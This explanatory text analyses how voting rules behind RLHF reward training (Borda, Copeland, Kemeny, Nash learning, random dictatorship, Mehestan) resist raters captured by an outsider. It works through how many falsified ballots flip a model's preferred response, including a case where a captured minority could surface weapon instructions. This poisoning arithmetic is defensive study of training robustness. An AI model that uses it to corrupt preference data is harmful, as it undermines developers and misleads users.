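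A more basic objection is that the theorem concerns a fixed list of responses that raters compare repeatedly. Dai and Fleisig observe that language models have a vast space of possible outputs and that the model changes as the data comes in, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats this point. Most responses in a training set appear in only one or a few comparisons. The Borda result is therefore a description of how a fit tends to weigh different kinds of response, not an exact formula for what a particular reward model will do.

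### Rules based on pairwise majorities

Two well-known alternatives to Borda start from majority comparisons. Copeland's rule gives each response one point for every majority comparison it wins and takes one away for every loss. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots, counting one disagreement each time the ranking and a rater put a pair of responses in opposite orders. Both rules put a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Finding the exact Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list of responses.

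A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can use either rule, since both need only the share of raters who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points by position, only Borda and rescaled versions of it can be computed from those shares. Plurality, for example, depends on how many raters rank each response first, which the shares don't determine.

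Developers can also get Copeland's rule from the standard training method. If several raters judge each pair and the developer passes on only the majority label, every share p(A, C) becomes 0 or 1. The right-hand side of the equation above is then the number of majority comparisons that A wins, so a fit with evenly sampled pairs ranks responses by Copeland score. Developers therefore choose between two voting rules when they decide whether to pass on vote shares or majority labels.

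If only one rater labels each pair, these two options are the same. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF then follows pairwise majorities, but this offers little protection because the majority on each pair is a single person.

### Two examples with 100 raters

Suppose 55 raters rank A > B > C > D > E and 45 rank B > A > C > D > E. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats the other responses unanimously, so A is the Condorcet winner. A also wins the Borda count, with 355 points to B's 345.

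The raters who prefer B can reverse the Borda result on their own. If four of them rank A last instead of second, A loses 12 points and B wins by 345 to 343. With ten pairs per rater, the four have falsified 12 of 1,000 pairwise judgments. None of the 12 compares A with B, so someone who audited only the A–B comparisons would find nothing wrong. The same false ballots don't change the winner under Copeland's or Kemeny's rule, because A is the first choice of 55 raters and wins every majority comparison however the other 45 vote.

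An outsider could instead capture raters who honestly prefer A. Under Borda, each can shift the gap five points by moving B from second to first and A from first to last, so three are enough to overcome A's ten-point lead. Under either majority-based rule, the outsider needs six to turn 55–45 into 49–51.

Borda does badly here because of the fillers C, D and E, which nobody wants. A leads B by ten points regardless of the number of fillers, but each additional filler lets a rater take one more point from A. With no fillers, Borda is a majority vote and the outsider needs six captured raters. With 13 responses in all, a single B-supporter who ranks A last takes 11 points from A and makes B win. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which treats benchmark tasks as voters and AI models as candidates, gives the general reason: adding or removing other candidates can change two candidates'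 average win rates but never the majority comparison between them.

Borda becomes the harder rule to manipulate when the rival response is divisive. Suppose 51 raters rank A > C > D > E > B and 49 rank B > A > C > D > E. A is again the Condorcet winner, but beats B by only 51 to 49. If an outsider captures two of A's supporters and has them rank B first, B beats every other response by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Under Borda, A originally leads B by 351 points to 196. Each captured A-supporter can narrow that gap by at most eight points, so the outsider needs 20 of them to put B ahead.

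| Rule | Captured A-supporters needed, first example | Captured A-supporters needed, second example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 | 20 |
| Copeland or Kemeny | 6 | 2 |

In the second example, B's supporters cannot make B the Borda winner by ranking A last. Even if all 49 did so, A would still have 204 points to B's 196. But if at least 26 of them rank A last and move the others up, C overtakes A and wins, although all 100 raters actually prefer A to C.

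Neither rule is safer in general. If there are m responses, one ballot can shift the Borda gap between two of them by at most 2(m−1) points, so a lead of L points is safe against fewer than L / (2(m−1)) changed ballots. A head-to-head lead of v votes is safe against fewer than v/2 changed ballots, however many responses there are. A prompt with two good answers and several poor ones resembles the first example, and a prompt with an answer that half the raters love and half hate resembles the second. A developer will probably meet both kinds of prompt, and may not know in advance which is which.

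### Breakdown points and breakdown functions

The margin of victory is the number of ballots needed to replace the winner, but the rest of the ranking matters too, because training uses the scores of all the responses. For numerical estimates, statisticians use a related measure called the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to push an estimate arbitrarily far from its honest value. It is practically zero for a mean, since one enormous number is enough, and about one half for a median.

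A ranking can't move arbitrarily far, since the worst that can happen is a complete reversal. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore use a breakdown function:

ε*(δ) = the smallest share of ballots that someone must change to move the combined ranking by a distance of at least δ

The distance is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for a complete reversal.

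In the second example, the Kemeny ranking is A > C > D > E > B. Changing two ballots (2% of the total) turns it into B > A > C > D > E, which reverses four of the ten pairs and so moves the ranking by 0.4. The Borda ranking is A > C > B > D > E, and it stays the same unless at least seven ballots change.

Goibert and colleagues derive a lower bound that covers both rules. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the smallest average distance from the ballots. So does Borda, if distance means the sum of squared differences in rank. For such a rule, let D(σ) be the average distance of the ballots from a ranking σ. A ranking σ can only take over if corrupted ballots make up the amount by which it trails each other ranking ν. This gives

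ε*(δ) ≥ min over σ, max over ν, of (D(σ) − D(ν)) / (2 × M(σ, ν))

where σ runs over the rankings at least δ away from the honest result, and M(σ, ν) is the most by which any single ballot can be farther from σ than from ν. The factor of 2 is there because a changed ballot can go from favoring ν by M(σ, ν) to favoring σ by the same amount. As with the Borda lead above, the bound divides a lead by the most that changing one ballot can do to close it. In the first example, the bound for Kemeny's rule is 5%, just under the six ballots out of 100 that an outsider actually needs.

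Goibert and colleagues also give an upper bound for Kemeny's rule, based on an attack that replaces ballots identical to the combined ranking with its reverse, so the bound applies only when there are enough such ballots. For one set of preferences over four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution reversed more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. They compared Kemeny's rule with Borda and a third rule on the same preferences and found that none was more robust at every distance. They plotted only lower bounds for the other two rules, so the worked examples above are clearer evidence that neither Borda nor Kemeny is always more robust.

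The share of ballots an outsider must change depends on how much the raters agree, so the 5% figure doesn't apply to all preferences. If nearly all raters submit the same ranking, an outsider must change a large share of the ballots to alter the result. But a slight change can completely reverse the Kemeny ranking if the ballots are spread almost evenly over all possible rankings. In a common intermediate case, raters agree on everything except the order of two neighbors. An outsider can then reverse those two by changing a few ballots but can't do much else, which is still useful to someone who only wants a product to rank above its closest competitor.

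### Allowing ties

Because close pairs are the easiest to reverse, Goibert and colleagues propose leaving them tied. Their method starts from the Kemeny ranking and ties neighboring items when the split between every two of them is within a set tolerance of even. With a tolerance of five percentage points, and ballots concentrated on two nearly identical rankings, it came close to the best robustness possible. On randomly generated preferences, it also made the ranking considerably more robust with a negligible loss of accuracy. With a tolerance of 50 points, the method ties every item, so manipulated ballots can't change the ranking, but the ranking is useless because it no longer distinguishes between items.

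Part of the improvement comes from the main measure of damage, which doesn't count an attack that merely breaks a tie. But if A and B are tied for first place, an outsider who promotes B gains a great deal by breaking the tie. For training, the method would help only if the developer kept the tied scores equal or left such pairs out, instead of letting a later stage pick one.

### Experiments with Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

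*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these rules recover a known true ranking from partly corrupted ballots. The honest ballots came from the Mallows model, in which each pair ranked in the opposite order to the true ranking multiplies a ballot's probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. A small φ means that raters mostly agree.

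The combined ranking provably stays the same as long as the corrupted share of ballots is below a certain threshold. Under the Mallows model, this threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/m for Copeland and 1/m^1.5 for Borda as the number of responses, m, grows. Both thresholds come from a general argument and are far from exact, so the comparison doesn't show that Copeland is safer. For seven responses and φ = 0.6, the Copeland threshold is about 1.4%, but raters split 62.5% to 37.5% between neighbors in the true ranking, so in a large pool an outsider would have to change at least 12.5% of the ballots to reverse any majority.

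In the main experiment, 3,000 raters ranked seven responses, and the experimenters replaced between 1% and 45% of the ballots with the exact reverse of the true ranking. The raters combined their ballots without a central server, by repeatedly averaging with their neighbors in a network. Early in this process Copeland failed at lower levels of corruption than Borda, but later its errors were smaller. A further test varied the number of raters and responses and recorded the lowest level of corruption that changed the ranking. Copeland tolerated at least as much corruption as Borda for every number of responses tested with 250 raters, but the reverse was true with 500. With ten responses and 250 raters, the ranking changed at 1% corruption under Borda and 6.5% under Copeland. With 500 raters, those levels rose to 10.2% and 8.3%. With 100 raters, both rules failed at 1%, apparently the lowest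 level tested. Each figure depends on the worst of many random trials, so small differences between the rules probably mean little.

A test without the network gives the clearest comparison. One hundred raters ranked eight responses, with φ = 0.5, and the experimenters replaced 30% of the ballots. The table gives the average number of pairs, out of 28, that each rule then put in the wrong order.

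| Rule | 30% random ballots | 30% exactly reversed ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |

All three rules did well considering that almost a third of the ballots were false. Borda made the most errors, and the difference between Copeland and Kemeny is negligible. However, this setup favors majority-based rules, because in the Mallows model most raters agree with the true order of every pair, and no response is divisive the way B is in the second example. An outsider who wanted to promote one response would also have a better strategy than reversing the whole ranking, which wastes effort on pairs the outsider doesn't care about.

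Le Caillec and colleagues also tested a repair called local Kemenization, which needs little computation. It starts with a Borda or Copeland ranking and swaps two neighbors whenever a majority prefers the lower one, until no such pair is left. In these tests the repaired rankings matched the Kemeny ranking almost perfectly. In the first worked example, the repair would also undo the effect of the four dishonest ballots, because 55 raters still prefer A to B. In the second it would do harm, because it would give the Borda ranking the weakness of majority rule. After the outsider captures two raters, the Borda ranking still has A first, but the repair would move B up past C and then past A, each time on a majority of 51 to 49.

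### Random errors in ranked ballots

The rules rank differently again when errors are random. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) simulated elections in which voters choose their rankings uniformly at random, and each ballot then has a small chance of being replaced by a new random ranking. The table gives the estimated probability that the winner changes. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

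| Rule | 3 options, 1% replaced | 3 options, 10% replaced | 4 options, 1% replaced | 4 options, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

For comparison, replacing 1% of ballots changes the result of a two-option majority vote 4.5% of the time. This is lower than the 6.4% for reversed votes in the previous section because a replacement vote matches the original half the time.

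Copeland's poor result may be largely due to ties. With three options, random ballots produce a cycle about 9% of the time, which gives all three options the same Copeland score. If the simulation broke ties at random in each count, the winner would change about 6% of the time even with no errors. Heilman's figures for Copeland do seem to approach about 6%, not zero, as the error rate falls. A fixed tie-breaking rule would probably remove much of Copeland's disadvantage.

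Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable of the balanced rules that give every voter little influence and never elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every majority comparison. If rules may elect a Condorcet loser, the simpler plurality rule should be at least as stable. The conjecture follows from a similar one about plurality, which mathematicians have proved only in some cases. The Borda version is therefore proved only for three options and errors so frequent that the recorded votes are almost unrelated to the original ones, which is an unrealistic level of error for raters.

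Borda can be stable against random errors and still be vulnerable to four dishonest raters. In a large pool of random ballots, each ballot adds an independent amount to the gap between two responses under both Borda and majority. Replacing 1% of the ballots leaves the correlation between the old and new gaps at 0.99 under either rule, so by Sheppard's formula the two responses switch order equally often. The formula does not account for how extreme a single ballot can be, which dishonest raters can exploit.

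Captured raters, however, submit the most extreme ballot allowed. Under majority, their ballots are no more extreme than anyone else's, because every ballot moves the gap between A and B by one vote. Under Borda with five responses, a captured rater's ballot moves the gap by four points, while a random ballot typically moves it by about √5, or 2.2. Relative to the typical lead, a captured rater therefore has about 1.8 times as much power under Borda as under majority, and this ratio approaches √6, or about 2.4, as the number of responses grows. An outsider who captures 100 of 10,001 raters in advance has a 69% chance of being able to decide the order of A and B under majority, and a 93% chance under Borda with five responses.

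These figures assume random ballots, which make every response equally popular. They are consistent with the second worked example, where Borda was the much safer rule because B's opponents ranked B last.

The table lists what protects each rule and when that protection is typically weak.

| Rule | Quantity that protects it | Typical weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, or a Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled vote shares | The winner's lead in points, compared with the points one ballot can shift | Two close favorites and many weak responses |
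| Copeland, or the same fit to majority labels | The narrowest majorities among the winner's comparisons | A divisive rival that the winner barely beats, or a cycle that leaves scores tied |
| Kemeny | The combined majorities on the pairs that a rival ranking would reverse | One response that narrowly loses to several others, so that a few ballots reverse many pairs at once |
| Borda followed by local Kemenization | The majorities between neighbors in the ranking | A divisive response that can climb past its neighbors on narrow majorities |
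| Kemeny with close pairs tied | The distance of each split from the tolerance for ties | A tied pair that a later stage of training has to separate |

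## Policies that spread probability over several responses

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it samples each answer from the probabilities in its policy. Raters therefore jointly determine the probability of each response. A few captured raters might shift these probabilities slightly or move nearly all the probability from one response to another, depending on the training method and how strongly the developer penalizes departures from the reference model.

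### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

The scores from standard reward training cannot represent a cycle of majority preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a method without scores in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of raters who would prefer the first. Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each draws a response, and its payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers that response to the other. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

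Voting theorists have known this solution since the 1960s as a maximal lottery. The margin of response X over response Y is the share of raters who prefer X to Y minus the share who prefer Y to X. A lottery p is maximal if, for every lottery q, a response drawn from p has an average margin of at least zero over a response drawn from q. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning without a penalty yields a maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. If a response is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

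Suppose that of 100 raters, 60 prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. At the equilibrium, each response must have an average margin of zero against the lottery, since otherwise a policy could gain by giving the better ones more often. For A and B this means

0.2 × p(B) − 0.1 × p(C) = 0 and 0.4 × p(C) − 0.2 × p(A) = 0

so C is twice as likely as B, and A is twice as likely as C. The model gives A 57% of the time, C 29% and B 14%. In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

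Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population whose preferences among three colors formed a perfectly symmetrical cycle. The model trained toward the maximal lottery named each color about a third of the time. The model trained on rewards always named the same color, and chance in training determined which one.

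When the raters' combined preferences form a cycle, the lottery also changes only slightly in response to small changes in the pool. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one type of rater prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, a third prefers C to B, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the three types have 98, 101 and 101 members, Nash learning chooses A and B with probability 33.7% each and C with probability 32.7%, while reward maximization always chooses A. If four raters then change type so that the groups have 102, 99 and 99 members, no probability under Nash learning moves by more than 1.4 percentage points, but reward maximization switches to always choosing B.

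### The jump at a near tie

The probabilities change gradually while the majority preferences form a cycle, but they can jump when the cycle breaks. In the example with 100 raters, suppose an outsider gradually gets raters who prefer C to A to reverse that preference. When C's lead over A has shrunk to 51–49, the model still gives C 32% of the time. If two more raters switch, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's probability drops to zero.

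With only two responses, preferences cannot form a cycle, and unregularized Nash learning is a majority vote. Kim and colleagues use this case to show how fragile reward maximization and Nash learning are. If a share ½ + ε of raters prefers A and ½ − ε prefers B, both methods give A every time, however small ε is. If ε changes sign, both give B every time. When 1,001 raters split 501 to 500, one rater in the majority can change every answer the model gives to that prompt by switching sides. The earlier results about majority votes, including the square-root threshold, therefore all apply.

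### How a penalty smooths the jump

In practice, developers usually add the penalty τ × KL for departing from the reference model. Let s be the share of raters who prefer A, and let the odds of A be its probability divided by B's. Under reward training, including DPO, the best policy then satisfies

odds of A = reference odds × (s / (1 − s))^(1/τ)

For Nash learning, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, give a general formula, which for two responses reduces to

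odds of A = reference odds × e^((2s − 1)/(2τ))

The table shows how often the model gives A if the reference model assigns both responses equal probability. The default τ for DPO is 0.1, and Munos and colleagues used 0.008 in their reported experiments.

| Raters who prefer A | No penalty | Reward training, τ = 1 | Reward training, τ = 0.1 | Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | Nash learning, τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
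| 49% | 0% | 49% | 40% | 47.5% | 22% |
| 51% | 100% | 51% | 60% | 52.5% | 78% |
| 55% | 100% | 55% | 88% | 62% | 99.8% |

Near an even split, switching 1% of the votes moves A's probability by about 1/τ percentage points under reward training and a quarter of that under Nash learning. With DPO's default τ, a small captured group can therefore shift the probability by about ten times its share of the pool. This effect is far smaller than a complete reversal, but it is more dependable, because even a group too small to change the majority moves the probabilities a little.

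The reference model matters as much as τ. If it gives A 99% of the time, then under reward training with τ = 0.1, B needs the support of about 61% of raters to appear in half the answers. Around that 61–39 split, each 1% of the votes again moves the outcome by about ten points. The penalty has therefore made the outcome sensitive at a split that looks safely decided. Such lopsided references are common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, drew pairs of responses from two open models and found that one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because the probability of a longer response is a product of more numbers below one.

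Holliday and colleagues measured the power of single raters in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people ranked four responses to each of 1,399 prompts. They computed the policies that DPO and Nash learning would produce from several open reference models. Depending on the settings, a single rater could change a response's probability by at least one percentage point on between 13 and 332 of the prompts, by moving the response up or down or by leaving the pool. These numbers are fairly low given that one person is about 6% of such a pool, probably in part because the reference models often put nearly all the probability on one of the four responses. The changes could be large, though, and could run opposite to the rater's preference. In one case, adding a rater who ranked a response first lowered its probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. When the team trained models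 with DPO, the results closely matched the computed ones. For Nash learning, the match was good overall, with some extreme exceptions.

Under Nash learning with a weak penalty, a rater can lower a response's probability by ranking it higher on an existing ballot. Holliday and colleagues prove that with complete rankings this can happen only if τ is below 1/8. An outsider who tells captured raters to promote B might therefore make B less likely, but this happens too rarely to offer much protection. The effect appeared in about 5% of the prompts on which a single rater mattered at τ = 0.01, and in none at τ = 0.1.

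### Random dictatorship

In the table's column for reward training with τ = 1, a group's power is exactly its share of the pool. Random dictatorship achieves this for any number of responses and without a reference model. It picks one rater at random and returns that rater's favorite response, so each response's probability is the share of raters who rank it first. Captured raters who make up 2% of the pool decide 2% of the answers and have no effect on the rest, regardless of how close the vote is or whether the outsider has seen the other ballots.

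A random dictatorship draws one rater at random and returns that rater's favorite response. Raters also have no reason to lie under this rule, because a ballot matters only when it alone decides the answer. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never choose a response when everyone prefers some other one, a consequence of a 1977 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

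A drawback of the rule is that it ignores everything below first place. If half the raters rank A first and C last, the other half rank C first and A last, and all of them find B nearly as good as their favorite, the model never gives B. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) warns that the rule can carry out a majority's weak preferences while doing disproportionate harm to a minority.

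### Limiting a group's power by its size

Kim and colleagues turn the main strength of random dictatorship into a test that other rules can pass to a lesser degree. Take all the raters whose true favorite is response k, and let w be their share of the pool. They may submit any rankings they like, while everybody else's ballots stay fixed. A rule has population-bounded manipulability if the probability of k then never exceeds

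γ₁ × w + γ₂, with γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

for some fixed γ₁ and γ₂. Only a group that includes everybody can then make the model give its favorite every time. Random dictatorship passes with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0, the strongest version. The bound also covers an outsider who promotes k, if w includes both the captured raters and k's honest supporters.

Any rule that always follows the majority fails this test even when every rater is honest, because 51% of raters can then determine every answer. It is more worrying when a minority gains that control. Suppose 30% of raters rank A > B > C, 45% rank B > A > C, and 25% rank C > A > B. A wins the Borda count, which reward maximization follows, with an average of 1.3 points per rater to B's 1.2. If the 45% who prefer B falsely rank C above A, A's average drops to 0.85 and B wins, so a minority gets its preferred answer every time.

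Maximal lotteries fail in a stranger way. Suppose 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of raters favor A, B and C respectively, and each rater is indifferent between the other two responses. A narrowly beats both rivals, so the model always gives A. If C's supporters pretend to prefer B to A, they create a cycle in which B beats A by a wide margin, while A beats C and C beats B by only one percentage point each. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C's probability jumps from 0% to 94%, even though its supporters changed no comparison involving C. The closer the three groups are in size, the closer this probability gets to 100%, so the rule fails for every choice of γ₁ and γ₂.

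Random dictatorship would avoid both takeovers, but a developer who has only pairwise comparisons cannot compute it. Kim and colleagues show this with two pools of raters. In the first, a third of raters rank A > B > C, a third B > A > C, and a third C > A > B. In the second, two-thirds rank A > B > C and the rest rank C > B > A. In both pools, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. But random dictatorship would choose B a third of the time in the first pool and never in the second, because nobody in the second pool ranks B first.

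The algorithm uses only an upper limit on each response's first-place support. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in each of its comparisons, so its first-place share can't exceed u, the lowest share of raters who prefer it in any comparison. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to u. In the Borda example, u is 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C, so the model gives them 44%, 36% and 20% of the time. If B's supporters lie as before, B rises to 45%, which is their share of the raters.

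In general, a group that makes up a share w of the raters can raise its favorite response's probability to at most u / (u + 1 − w), where u is the response's worst result against any rival. This limit is never above (w + 1)/2, but it is usually much lower. For a group of 2%, (w + 1)/2 allows up to 51% of the answers. If nobody outside that group prefers the response to its strongest rival, u is 2% and the limit is also 2%. A popular second choice with a u of about 0.5 could reach 34%, but it might have that much probability even if nobody lied.

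Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, drawing 100,000 comparisons for each run. Raising a setting called β makes the policy favor responses with a high u more sharply. At β = 1, a group that misreported raised its favorite's probability by an average of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for Nash learning and 6.1 for reward maximization. But proportionality reduced how often raters preferred the policy's movie to a random one. At β = 0, the basic version, they preferred it 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward maximization and 77% for Nash learning. Raising β recovers these wins but eventually brings back the jump at a near tie. The team also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and found a similar trade-off between proportionality and wins on questions about favorite colors. They did not measure manipulation in that experiment,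 so the evidence that the method resists misreporting comes only from the movie data.

### When 2% of the answers is too many

Proportional rules guarantee a small group of raters a small share of control, instead of a small chance of total control. If 98% of raters reject a response, a majority vote will never select it. Under random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen rater for each answer, a captured 2% of raters can make it appear in 2% of answers. That is tolerable for movie recommendations, but if the response contains instructions for a weapon, a user who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) praises random dictatorship for giving minorities their share, but cites the economist Richard Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions".

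A developer can answer this objection by setting hard limits outside the vote, so that raters' choices only divide the probability among permitted responses. Xiao and colleagues provide the mathematics, although they used it to stop their model from producing meaningless text. They fix a set of acceptable responses and penalize all others. As the penalty grows without limit, the other responses' probability falls to zero, while the acceptable ones keep the proportions that the reward model implies. The theorem holds for any set, including one that excludes dangerous answers. The ordinary KL penalty is a poor substitute, even with a reference model that the developer considers safe. At τ = 0.1, a score advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, so a captured reward model could make a very rare answer common.

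Hard limits are only as reliable as the process that sets them. If a developer trains the filter on ratings from the same pool, the outsider can attack the filter instead. Limits also don't block responses that nobody thought to forbid, such as a recommendation for a particular product. In those cases, an outsider who controls 2% of the raters would still determine 2% of the answers.

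## Items that only a few raters judge

The earlier calculations about majorities assumed that the whole pool votes on every pair of responses, but developers rarely collect training data that way. In Anthropic's early project one person made each choice, and in MultiPref four people did. A tiny fraction of the pool can therefore be the majority on a particular item (a response, prompt or pair of responses that raters judge).

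### Ten captured raters among 1,000

Suppose that 1,000 raters make 30 judgments each and that three raters judge each item, which gives 10,000 items. An outsider controls ten of the raters and needs two of the three on an item to decide its majority. If the developer assigns raters at random, the chance that a given item gets at least two of the ten is

[C(10, 2) × 990 + C(10, 3)] / C(1000, 3) = 44,670 / 166,167,000 ≈ 0.027%

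The outsider can expect to control about three items in the whole dataset and cannot choose which ones. Another 2.9% of items have one captured rater, who decides the result only when the two honest raters disagree.

If raters choose their own items, the ten can coordinate to judge the same ones. They have 300 judgments in total and controlling an item takes two, so they can control 150 items of the outsider's choice. Captured raters who are among the busiest in the pool can control far more. Ten people who supply 20% of all judgments could control 30% of the items.

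The table keeps the total at 30,000 judgments and varies the number of raters per item.

| Raters per item | Items | Captured majorities, random assignment | Captured majorities, raters choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.7 | 150 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.04 | 100 |

When items are assigned at random, larger panels make it extremely rare for manipulated raters to form a majority. Larger panels protect much less against raters who coordinate. As panels grow, the outsider controls fewer items, but the share of items it controls rises from 1% to 1.7%. Random assignment is therefore a more important protection than panel size, and a developer weakens it by letting raters skip items until they reach the ones they want.

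### Why the mean and the median fail

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for numerical scores. Voting is sparse when there are too many items for each rater to score more than a small fraction of them.

One extreme report can move a mean anywhere if scores are unbounded. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 helps only a little when few raters judge an item. If two honest raters give 5, a third who reports 100 raises the mean from 5 to about 37.

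The median's breakdown point of about one half protects an item only if most of that item's raters are honest. If an item's only rater is manipulated, that rater's score is the median. One rater can also change the median sharply on an item with many raters. If 1,000 raters give 0 and 1,000 give 100, one more rater can make the median either 0 or 100.

### A cap on each rater's effect

Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a different guarantee, Lipschitz resilience. An aggregation rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one rater changes no item's score by more than L, whatever the raters have reported. So F captured raters can move a score by at most F × L from its value without them, even on an item that no honest rater has judged. A rater who switches from an honest report to a false one can move a score by up to 2L, because the switch amounts to removing one rater and adding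 another.

The quadratically regularized median has this property. It gives an item the score z that minimizes

z² / (2L) + sum over the item's raters of |z − rater's score|

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. To see what the first term does, think of forces acting on z. Each rater pulls z toward their own score with a strength of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls z toward zero with a strength of z/L, so the pull grows as z moves away. The forces balance when

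z = L × (number of raters above z − number of raters below z)

unless z reaches a rater's score first and stops there.

Let L be 1. Three raters who give 5 pull upward with a combined strength of 3, so z settles at 3. If a fourth rater reports −100, the net upward pull is 2 and z drops to 2. A report of −1,000,000 would have the same effect. Ten raters who give 5 could pull z as far as 10, but it stops at 5 because above 5 all ten would pull it back down.

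| Reported scores | Mean | Median | Regularized median, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters at 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Three at 5, one at −100 | −21.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Ten at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One at −100 | −100 | −100 | −1 |

The guarantee holds because one more rater changes the net pull by at most 1, and moving z by L is enough to offset this. When an item has many honest raters, the first few captured raters may have no effect. With ten honest raters at 5, five captured raters who report −100 leave the score at 5, and a sixth lowers it to 4.

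As L grows, the rule approaches the ordinary median and the protection disappears. The cap also applies to each account, so it doesn't stop someone who can create many accounts. With L at 0.01, 1,000 fake accounts can still move a score by 10. Allouah and colleagues extend the guarantee to fractional votes, so an account with a tenth of a vote can move a score by at most L/10. Developers could therefore partly limit this attack by giving unverified accounts less weight.

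### Mehestan

Sparse scores are also hard to combine because raters use the scale differently and see different items. Suppose four items have true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One group of raters scores only the first three, and another scores only the last three. A simple correction is to rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. The first group's score for the third item then becomes 1, because it is the highest they gave, and the second group's score for the fourth item becomes 1 for the same reason. If the first group is larger, the median gives the third and fourth items the same score, although nobody disagrees about their values.

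Mehestan, an algorithm that Allouah and colleagues named after an early Asian proto-parliament, corrects for this in four steps:

1. It rescales each rater's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. It compares the gaps between a rater's scores with the gaps that other raters left between the same items, and uses the ratios to stretch or compress the rater's scale.
3. It compares the stretched scores on items that raters have in common, and shifts each rater's scores up or down to match the others.
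4. It combines the adjusted scores for each item with the regularized median.

In the example, both groups leave a gap of 2/3 between the second and third items after step 1, so their scales already match. Step 3 raises the second group's scores by 1/3 relative to the first group's. With enough raters, the four items are then in the right order, and the gaps between them are in the right proportions.

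Steps 2 and 3 also let a captured rater change the scores of items that rater never judged, by distorting other people's scales. Mehestan therefore limits how far any one comparison can pull a scale by clipping the suggested adjustments to an interval around their regularized median before averaging them. The interval widens as more raters contribute, so with enough honest raters, the result is the plain average. Because one rater can influence a final score through several steps, Mehestan runs each step with a constant of L/7 to keep their total influence within L.

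Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is Lipschitz resilient. They also prove that it recovers a shared preference, up to a common stretch and shift, under three conditions. All raters must agree apart from their use of the scale. Every two raters must have scored at least two items in common, and each must have given those items different scores. Finally, each item must have at least N₀ raters, where

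N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true values / smallest nonzero gap)²

In the example with four items, the ratio of the gaps is 4, so N₀ is 128/L, or 1,280 raters per item when L is 0.1. The proof appears to use L where the algorithm uses L/7, in which case the safe number is seven times as high. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer raters may be enough in practice. Under the formula, halving the power of each rater doubles the number required. It is not known whether a better algorithm could avoid this tradeoff. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can always recover a preference that only a majority shares.

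Tests of Mehestan used synthetic scores from 150 raters for 300 items. Honest raters shared one set of true values but used different scales, and half never scored the best items while the other half never scored the worst. Each result was the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the true values, averaged over 20 runs. Without attackers, Mehestan recovered the true values once raters had scored enough items, while rescaling followed by an ordinary median did not. The simpler method did better when scores were very sparse, probably because too few raters had scored the same items.

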